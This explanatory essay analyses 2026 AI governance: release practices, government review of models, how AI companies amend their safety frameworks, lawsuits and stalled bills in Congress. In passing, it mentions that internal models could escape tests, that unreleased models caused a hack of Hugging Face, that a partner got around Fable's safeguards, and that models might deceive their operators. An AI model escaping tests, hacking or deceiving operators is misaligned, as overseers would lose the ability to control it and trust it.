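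Different methods may explain part of the divide between AI safety and ethics researchers. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines and valued studies of human subjects less. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings both groups together, so their sample may understate the divide.

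None of these studies measured disagreement about policy. Roytburg and Miller note that both communities broadly supported the 2023 call for a moratorium on AI research, so researchers who never write papers together may still want the same law.

### What do polls show about particular policies?

The public is not divided into these camps, and broad support for regulation is weak evidence of which camp's policy people would choose. *Pause Advocacy*, an online reference page, cites a 2025 Gallup finding that 97% of Americans think AI safety should have rules. The page also reports that 64% support a pause until AI is proven safe. If both figures are right, at least about a third of Americans want rules but do not support such a pause.

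Even the 64% may include people who want different things. A supporter of Lifland's plan would say yes to a pause until AI is safe, but so might someone who expects a few months of tests to show that it is. The question doesn't mention China or ask whether one company should stop alone. Because it only allows a yes or no, it also doesn't show whether these respondents would prefer required testing to a pause, or the status quo to a pause without China.

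A more useful survey would ask people to rank the voluntary scheme, required testing, a pause by the United States alone, a pause by international agreement, and stricter liability for companies. These five policies form ten pairs, and AIPI compared one of them when it asked about required and voluntary review.

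## Does a split among critics explain AI release practices?

An AI company's management normally decides who may use a new model, and critics have no vote. A split among critics can therefore protect a release practice only indirectly. Managers may feel less pressure to change it if staff and customers want different things, and legislators may struggle to agree on a law that would overrule the company.

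### Four ways to release a model

| Option | Who can use the model | Who decides | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The company's staff | Management | A trained model stays inside the company |
| Selected users | Partners the company approves | Management, sometimes under government pressure | Everyone else stays out |
| General access | Anyone, through an app or online service | Management | The model stays available until the company withdraws it |
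| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Management before publication, nobody afterwards | Copies stay in circulation |

The default is caution before a release and access after one. Open weights are the extreme case because a company cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Someone who thinks a model is safe today may still oppose publishing its weights, much as a fiscal conservative may oppose extra spending in a recession because they fear it will be impossible to cut later.

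Companies have used all four options for years. In February 2019, OpenAI announced its text-generating model GPT-2 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce misleading text in bulk. It published larger versions in stages and the full model that November. In 2020, it offered GPT-3 only through its own online service, at first to users it had approved.

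Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first model, Claude, for about six months, just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Anthropic was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. After ChatGPT's success, the leading American companies usually offered new models to the public quickly, and most kept the weights of their best models private.

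In April 2026, Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to selected companies and agencies, so they could repair flaws in their software. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how access became contentious and how the European Union negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered to let it in. Those left out broadly wanted the same thing, so a split between critics with opposite demands doesn't explain the restriction. Anthropic's fear that attackers would use the model for hacking explains it well enough. Large models are also expensive to run, which gives any company another reason to limit the number of users.

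### Models that companies hold back

By November 2026, according to an essay by Amodei, Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Both decisions were separate from the training delay that Amodei announced in the same essay.

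Anthropic's critics did want opposite things. In June, the company acknowledged that many users found the safeguards on its Fable 5 model too broad. In November, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable successors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

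However, that split does not explain the pause, because management changed its practice rather than keeping it. Management may have acted for the reason it gave, but it also had reason to fear the government, which had forced it to withdraw two models in June after a dispute about safeguards. The pause delayed sales, but Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after Amodei published the essay, so investors do not seem to have expected serious damage. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially because the essay contained several other announcements.

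The pause is a form of gatekeeping because Anthropic decides when its classifiers are good enough for a release, and customers who think they already are cannot force one.

Some employees have a more basic disagreement with their companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at both companies. Each company has unreleased models far more powerful than its public ones and has struggled to make them safe enough to release. People there are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders think researchers can solve the control problem, while others think the companies should stop training.

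Internal use may not seem like a compromise to people who want a model released or to those who want it never trained. An internal model can still escape from a test or help to build a stronger model, and outsiders have little chance to examine it. Unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Someone worried about corporate power might also prefer a model that everyone can use, or no model, to one that only its owner can use.

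Suppose that, of 100 people, 40 want a company to train and release its next model, 25 want it to train the model only for internal use, and 35 want it not to train the model. If the groups of 40 and 35 both rank internal use second, it beats release by 60 to 40 and beats not training by 65 to 35. Internal use is then the Condorcet winner, and the split between critics who want opposite changes explains why it survives. If both groups rank internal use last, it loses to each alternative by 75 to 25.

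Once the company has trained the model, though, internal use continues until someone decides otherwise. It could therefore continue even if 75 of the 100 people ranked it last, while they argued about whether the company should have built the model at all. Mills's sources described what people at the companies were debating, not how they ranked the options, so we can't tell which situation is closer to the truth.

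Commercial motives can favour either releasing a model or withholding it. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety, which would favour release. But a company can also profit from a model it keeps to itself, by using it for research or selling products built with it. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

### The dispute over open weights

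Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, has done the opposite. It released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in July 2026, and on 4 November it published the weights of a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing cyberattack material from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, already in circulation, had scored 33%, so by this measure the new model is still much more capable of hacking.

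Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, thought it unusual for a company to describe so frankly how it had reduced a model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Maier also noted that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights were available. Publishing the weights made those checks possible, but it also allowed anyone to try to train the missing skills back in.

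Critics might object to this release for opposite reasons. Some would want Moonshot to keep the weights private, while security researchers might want the hacking skills left in so they could test their own systems. But Moonshot had a good reason to publish whatever its critics thought. The Internet Governance Project describes open models as how China competes, and reports that the low price of another Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM 5.2, led businesses to adopt it. American critics also have no authority over what a Beijing company publishes, and an American law could not remove copies from the rest of the world.

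American companies can publish weights too, and in July some people in Washington talked about banning open models. Anthropic and OpenAI executives had privately warned officials that Chinese companies were catching up by "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the American models' answers. Jensen Huang's letter against restrictions came out on 24 July, during this debate. Anthropic did not sign it. Signing did not commit a company to openness, and Google signed although it keeps the weights of its Gemini models private.

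Support from powerful defenders, including the companies that signed Huang's letter, is enough to explain why American law still lets companies publish weights, even without a split among critics. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run these models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome as well as an argument about American leadership. People who want restrictions may disagree about whether to target all powerful open models or only Chinese ones, but there is little evidence that this disagreement has decided the matter.

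The idea that critics want opposite changes is more plausible for companies that keep their model weights private. Supporters of open weights want these companies to publish them, while others want the companies to limit access further. Even without this split, the companies would probably keep the weights private, because a rival with a copy could offer the same model without paying to train it. Nolan reports that Anthropic has tightened its security to make its models harder to steal.

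### Government review before release

In 2026, the US government became more involved in release decisions. President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June, he signed a narrower order requesting 30 days of review. According to Chatham House, lobbying had reduced this from the 90 days reportedly requested in an earlier version.

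The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency would identify with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. A company could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that the scheme could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, if its criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short.

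Amodei wanted the government to go further. On 10 June, he wrote that the release of models that failed to meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He proposed compulsory outside tests for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

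Two days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, Sacks said on the government's side that a partner trusted by both the company and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new model releases.

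Critics of the ban wanted different things from the government:

- Anthropic wanted it to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures and a basis in technical facts.
- *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, whose title refers to the US medicines regulator, warned that improvised controls could turn out far worse than a permanent licensing agency.
- The Washington Examiner, in *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, called the action rushed, opaque and legally dubious. Officials had used narrow powers over exports to stop Americans from using an American model at home.
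- Chatham House was concerned about allies. The European Union had lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it.

The ban lasted 18 days, even though its critics were divided. Those who wanted a testing law and those who wanted no licensing at all could both prefer the situation before 12 June, and going back to it was the obvious alternative.

However, the government may have lifted the ban because it got what it wanted, rather than because of the critics. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions. Euronews (2026) quotes a letter indicating that the administration was satisfied, for the time being, with the steps Anthropic had taken to address the risks. The ban also worked against the government's own aims, since it kept Mythos from people who were using it to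 repair vulnerable software.

The dispute over review continued after the ban ended. OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to approved partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not optimal. Fortune (2026) concluded that the United States was still operating "essentially a licensing regime". The Internet Governance Project reported similar complaints that companies could not safely refuse a "voluntary" review because the government might retaliate, and that they had no written standards to meet and no way to appeal.

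Disagreement among critics may help protect the voluntary scheme, since some want compulsory tests and others want officials to stay out of release decisions. But events in May suggest a simpler explanation. Trump alone decided which order to sign, so the people who wanted a narrower one had to persuade only him.

Public opinion is also evidence that the split among critics doesn't fully explain release practices. Most voters in AIPI's survey preferred required review to voluntary review. If they could also agree on who should do the reviewing, the voluntary scheme would be surviving because something was blocking the alternative they agreed on.

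### When users made the same demand

OpenAI's users were much more united in August 2025. On 7 August, the company launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model lacked GPT-4o's warmth. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

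Three days after the launch, Altman said that GPT-4o would return. At first, paying users had to change a setting to see it. OpenAI soon restored it to the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before removing it again, according to VentureBeat. Free users did not get it back.

None of the three patterns fits this reversal, because the critics agreed and no veto stopped them. Their demand was unusually easy to agree on. People who missed GPT-4o for its warmth and people who preferred it for creative writing could ask for the same existing model, whereas people who want a new AI law have to agree on what it should contain. OpenAI could also restore GPT-4o without taking GPT-5 away from anyone.

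Money may have mattered as much as agreement. Ticong (2025) reports in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that users were cancelling their subscriptions. BTW Media noted at the time that the older models' return depended on continued demand.

Anthropic made a similar concession in 2026. It had limited Fable's ability to help people develop advanced AI models, and at first planned to send such requests to a weaker model without telling the user. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the company abandoned the secrecy after a backlash from the AI community. People could object to the secrecy whether they thought the limits protected the public or merely held back Anthropic's competitors.

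OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing that it would. Users protested and again asked the company to keep the model, but this time it refused, even though they agreed on what they wanted. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that most had moved to newer models, so it had less to lose than in August and could save the cost of maintaining an old model. The 0.1% figure probably understates demand, because people using the free version could not choose GPT-4o. Even so, the protesters were probably a small minority of ChatGPT's users, so management was overruling a united minority rather than blocking a broad agreement.

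## Who can overturn an AI company's safety policy?

The users who wanted GPT-4o back could cancel their subscriptions, but they had no vote on whether OpenAI kept it. Most critics of a company's safety policy are in the same position. To change the policy, they need to persuade one of the few people or bodies that can propose or block a change.

### Who can propose and who can refuse

| Who | Can they put forward a change? | How can they stop one? |
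|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and senior managers | Yes | By not proposing it |
| Board of directors | Yes, and it can replace the chief executive | By voting against it |
| Major investors | Informally | By using contract rights or withholding money |
| State attorneys general | They can set conditions for their consent | By going to court |
| Courts | Only after someone sues | By ruling it unlawful |
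| Large customers | When they negotiate a contract | By taking their business elsewhere |
| Key staff | Informally | By refusing to do the work, or leaving |
| Other users, campaigners and the public | They can only suggest one | By persuading someone higher up this table |

Some powers to overturn a company's decisions are formal and others only practical. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. The employees had no vote, but OpenAI could hardly have continued without them, and Altman was back within five days.

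Division matters much more to people with practical power than to those with formal power. If the employees had split between two candidates for chief executive, their threat would have been far weaker. A board that can veto a change, or an attorney general who can sue to stop one, doesn't need many allies.

Only the gatekeeping part of Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter model, the setter's power to keep proposals from being considered, applies here. The school superintendent in the model needed voters' approval, but a company's managers don't need approval from outside critics. The model's calculations of how far a setter can push voters therefore don't apply to those critics, and a worse default doesn't give managers more power over them.

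The theory of veto players is more useful inside the company. Suppose a safety framework has a strictness of 5 on the earlier scale, the chief executive wants 3, and most directors want 6. If the chief executive must propose any change and the board must approve it, the framework stays at 5. But the directors can replace the chief executive with someone who agrees with them, so she can block a stricter rule only while she keeps her job.

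### How companies amend their safety frameworks

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to choose a majority of its directors. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. The old version has no expiry date and stays in force until then.

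The Trust can block some decisions made under the policy, but it has no veto over the policy's wording. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a dangerous model largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. According to Anthropic's (2026) revision log, an April 2026 update also let the Trust request an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers. The board could in principle remove these powers by amending the policy again, although the Trust might then replace some of the directors.

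OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for severe risks. A Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to it and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee decides. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board can reverse the leaders' decisions. The procedure for updates includes no public notice period.

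OpenAI wrote its other framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Several senior officials and the advisory group may propose updates, and the legal department runs the process. Important changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight. The company must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so the public may learn of a change only after it has taken effect.

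Under California's law, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published safety framework. But the developer can avoid a violation by changing the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification.

AI companies rewrite their own safety policies. Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and amended it four times by 8 July. One of the July changes required the company to share complete, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. On 2 December, the July version was still the newest on Anthropic's list of versions (Anthropic, 2026).

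OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. At that level, the existing rules required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the company had paused some of its most advanced training.

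On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. The old framework had therefore stayed in force during the rewrite. Although this default was strict, it gave outsiders no veto, because OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were good enough to end the halt.

### Anthropic drops a unilateral commitment

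Anthropic's February revision was controversial because it removed the company's commitment, made in earlier versions, not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separated the steps Anthropic would take regardless of other companies from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

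Anthropic argued that the old promise could make the world less safe. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It also found its earlier lists of required safeguards too rigid for models whose abilities nobody could predict in detail.

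People who wanted to keep the promise replied that a commitment matters most when competition makes it hard to keep. *Time* described the revision as Anthropic dropping its flagship safety pledge. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told *Time* that the change showed methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with AI's abilities. Painter welcomed the plan for more open reporting, but feared that danger could increase gradually without any single moment that caused alarm.

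The new policy did add some obligations. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company can use these reports to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Anthropic also promised that if it had a clear lead over its competitors, it would delay a highly capable model until it had a strong safety case. It made a similar promise that would apply if all its serious competitors had strong protections.

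But Anthropic judges whether most of these conditions apply. For example, it must commission an outside review if a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research. In July, it clarified that a model would not meet this condition if AI progress was steady, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic said the threshold should detect runaway acceleration. A critic could reply that a company whose progress depends that heavily on AI already needs outside review. The Trust can now request a review anyway, which partly answers this objection.

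The objectors wanted a stricter policy and the managers wanted a more flexible one. Their disagreement did not keep the existing policy in place, because the managers could propose the change, the board approved it, and the objectors had no vote.

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework also drew criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer structure but complained that the revision mostly failed to specify how certain the company must be that its safeguards work. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI no longer tracked the risk of models becoming dangerously persuasive. OpenAI had concluded that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and planned to handle it under other policies. OpenAI could have met both critics' demands at once, so a split between them doesn't explain why the revision stands.

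The same OpenAI framework lets competitors influence policy without voting on it. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

### Slowing down alone or together

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He considered six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months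 apart.

Lifland and his fellow forecasters estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they suspected the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. They expected a larger effect from a separate experiment in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If Anthropic continued this practice as AI progress accelerated, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

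Amodei mainly wanted the six-week delay to improve security and alignment, and it could do so even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date. The forecast is stronger evidence against any claim that the delay gives governments much extra time to prepare.

David Sacks thought companies that wanted to slow down should do so themselves. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic did not need Washington to force their competitors to slow down too. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, made a similar argument. When Amodei proposed federal legislation in November, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for a company bending regulation to serve its own interests (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

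Neither this complaint nor Karpf's similar one, that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, settles whether the rules would work. The stronger reply to Sacks is Anthropic's February argument that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. A six-week delay is a weak test of that argument because it is shorter than the usual gap between the leading companies.

Sacks thought Amodei's plan went too far, while Lifland thought it did not go far enough. Their disagreement could matter in Congress, but Anthropic did not need either man's consent to delay its own training. It also chose when to return to the subject. In October, it said it would produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

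Two groups of critics have asked courts to intervene, for opposite reasons. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

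On 12 November, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported that they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

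The two groups might cancel each other out in a legislature, but a court decides each case on its own facts and law, so the subscribers' opposition does not weaken the nonprofits' case. Both could lose, which would leave each company free to set its own pace. If the subscribers won, companies would find it riskier to slow down together, but Anthropic could still delay its own training because competition law targets agreements between companies. If the nonprofits won, the court would have a power over AI development that no outside critic has today. The complaints do not show how likely either group is to win.

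### When OpenAI needed consent

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later created a company to raise money and kept control of it. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit would own shares in the company but no longer control it. Investors had reason to support the change. SoftBank, for example, could reduce a planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

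Opponents of OpenAI's conversion wanted different things. In the open letter *Not For Private Gain*, former employees, legal scholars and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in control. A coalition of California charities wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to independent organisations. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now ran a competitor, sued to stop the conversion and also led a $97.4 billion bid for the assets the nonprofit controlled.

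Despite the opponents' differences, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would remain in control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Both had legal authority over the nonprofit because OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California. They could have gone to court to block a plan that misused charitable assets, even if its opponents didn't agree on an alternative.

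OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to oppose it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

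The full setter model fits OpenAI's case better than gatekeeping does, with two attorneys general in place of the voters. OpenAI's managers wanted a change and chose what to propose, but they had to offer something the attorneys general would accept. The managers still got a company that could raise money more easily. Some opponents, including Public Citizen, doubted that the foundation would be independent, partly because its board and the company's board had nearly the same members.

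It is hard to tell how much the attorneys general achieved on their own. The open letters may have helped persuade them, and Musk's lawsuit gave OpenAI another reason to be careful. But in OpenAI's own account, the attorneys general played a central part, and the conditions they obtained are much more specific than anything public criticism alone had won.

### When Anthropic refused a customer

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, had a different kind of power over Anthropic. It used Anthropic's model Claude under a contract worth up to $200 million and had to follow the company's rules. Two of those rules barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, the department demanded permission to use the model for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February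 to agree.

Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which could stop military contractors from using its models in their work for the department. Officials also raised the possibility of forcing the company to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei refused to drop either limit. On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would apply the label.

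Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They argued that the department was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in, and they asked their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. In this dispute, division threatened the people defending a policy, because if every company had kept the limits, the department would have had to accept them or do without the leading models.

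OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. Altman said it included similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics doubted the wording would enforce them. Within days, OpenAI added more explicit language against surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Having another supplier made it easier for the department to drop Anthropic, but Anthropic kept both of its limits.

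The attorneys general could go to court to stop OpenAI's plan, but the department could only make it expensive for Anthropic to refuse, unless it used the Defense Production Act. This is a likely reason for the different results, but the companies also differed. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so it could afford to lose the contract, although the supply-chain label put much more business at risk. Anthropic had also built its reputation on safety and might have lost staff if it had given in.

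Anthropic's compliance with the Commerce Department's order in June helps separate these explanations. The company and its reputation were much the same as in February, but this time the government used its legal powers over exports.

Anthropic challenged the supply-chain label in court. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a version of the label issued under a different law while it considered the case. Both courts had to decide only whether the government could punish Anthropic for insisting on its limits on surveillance and weapons, not whether those limits were wise.

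## How has disagreement among lawmakers shaped AI law?

AI companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks but not an act of Congress. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier AI models, although members of both parties had proposed several. Each proposal had to get past the people who control the agenda and those who can block a bill, and most also met objections from lawmakers or campaigners who wanted a different federal law.

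### Who can stop a bill in Congress?

| Who | Power over a bill | In 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House leaders | Keep it off the floor, unless 218 members sign a petition to force a vote | Republicans, under Speaker Mike Johnson | Democrats |
| Committee chairs | Decide whether their committee votes on it | Republicans, including Ted Cruz at Senate Commerce | Democrats |
| Senate majority leader | Decides when to bring it up | John Thune, a Republican | A Democrat |
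| Any 41 senators | Block most bills by refusing to end debate | No change | No change |
| President | Vetoes it, unless two thirds of both chambers override | Donald Trump | Donald Trump |

The first three rows list gatekeepers, and the last two list the blocking positions in Krehbiel's model of filibusters and vetoes. Most AI bills in 2026 never reached the last two. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Members of both parties urged House leaders to act at once (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced models (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol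 Hill*).

Johnson said that AI companies could "self-police". Yet House leaders found time that week for a bill about data centres and electricity prices, as Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) noted in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*. The leaders were therefore choosing among AI-related bills, and they delayed those on safety.

The safety bills might not have passed even without this apparent gatekeeping. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that none seemed to have a critical mass of support. Jay Obernolte, the leading Republican sponsor of one bill, doubted that extra weeks in session in September would produce a law. Speaker Johnson told NBC that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution". His description of Congress was fairly accurate, though a Speaker who opposed a bill would also have good reason to say that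 nobody had found the solution.

### Supporters of action who reject each other's bills

The table lists the main proposals and the objections to them from people who also want some action. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from what those people have said about other plans.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who else wants action but objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ban by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators | Amodei, who opposes a general pause |
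| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Make developers design against catastrophic risks, let the government block a release, override state AI laws | Senator Maria Cantwell, Anthropic and AI safety groups |
| FRONTIER Act, by Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Require safety frameworks, outside audits and incident reports under one national standard | Safety groups that want states to keep their powers |
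| SAFE AI Act, by Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Require safety frameworks and incident reports, allow emergency action against a model, let states go further | Probably lawmakers who insist on one national standard |
| Cantwell's framework | Have a federal agency set standards, with continuous testing by government and outside groups | Probably Republicans who want industry to take the lead |
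| Amodei's plan | Require risk assessments and outside tests, and limit how fast AI helps build its successors | Critics who think it too weak or too favourable to Anthropic |
| White House accord | Have companies adopt voluntary safety measures | Cantwell and others who want binding rules |

The Senate draft closely resembles the earlier example of licences and audits. The senators drafting it agreed that developers should have to guard against catastrophe, but they were fighting over who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Cantwell would use both. Government specialists would test whether a model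 helps with nuclear or biological weapons, and outside groups might test whether it deceives its operators.

These positions may be compatible. Cruz has not said that he would rather have no law than one with government testing, nor has Klobuchar said that she would rather have no law than one that relies on outside testers. But Cruz cancelled a committee session on the draft before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, and by mid-September the negotiators had still not published a text. OpenAI supported the talks more than any other company did. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

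Lawmakers were more seriously divided over whether to override state laws. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democrats' AI commission refused to support it the day it came out, saying it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the AFL-CIO trade union federation, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI safety group, opposed the override. On the Republican side, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise liked the idea of overriding state laws but preferred a bill from another committee. Industry groups objected too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

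The legal research group LawAI called the June draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework, but thought Congress should not pass it as written. It thought a similar bill with a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". LawAI therefore ranked a revised bill first, the status quo second and the June draft last. If many supporters of regulation felt the same way, a vote on the June draft would have made them look like opponents of any federal law.

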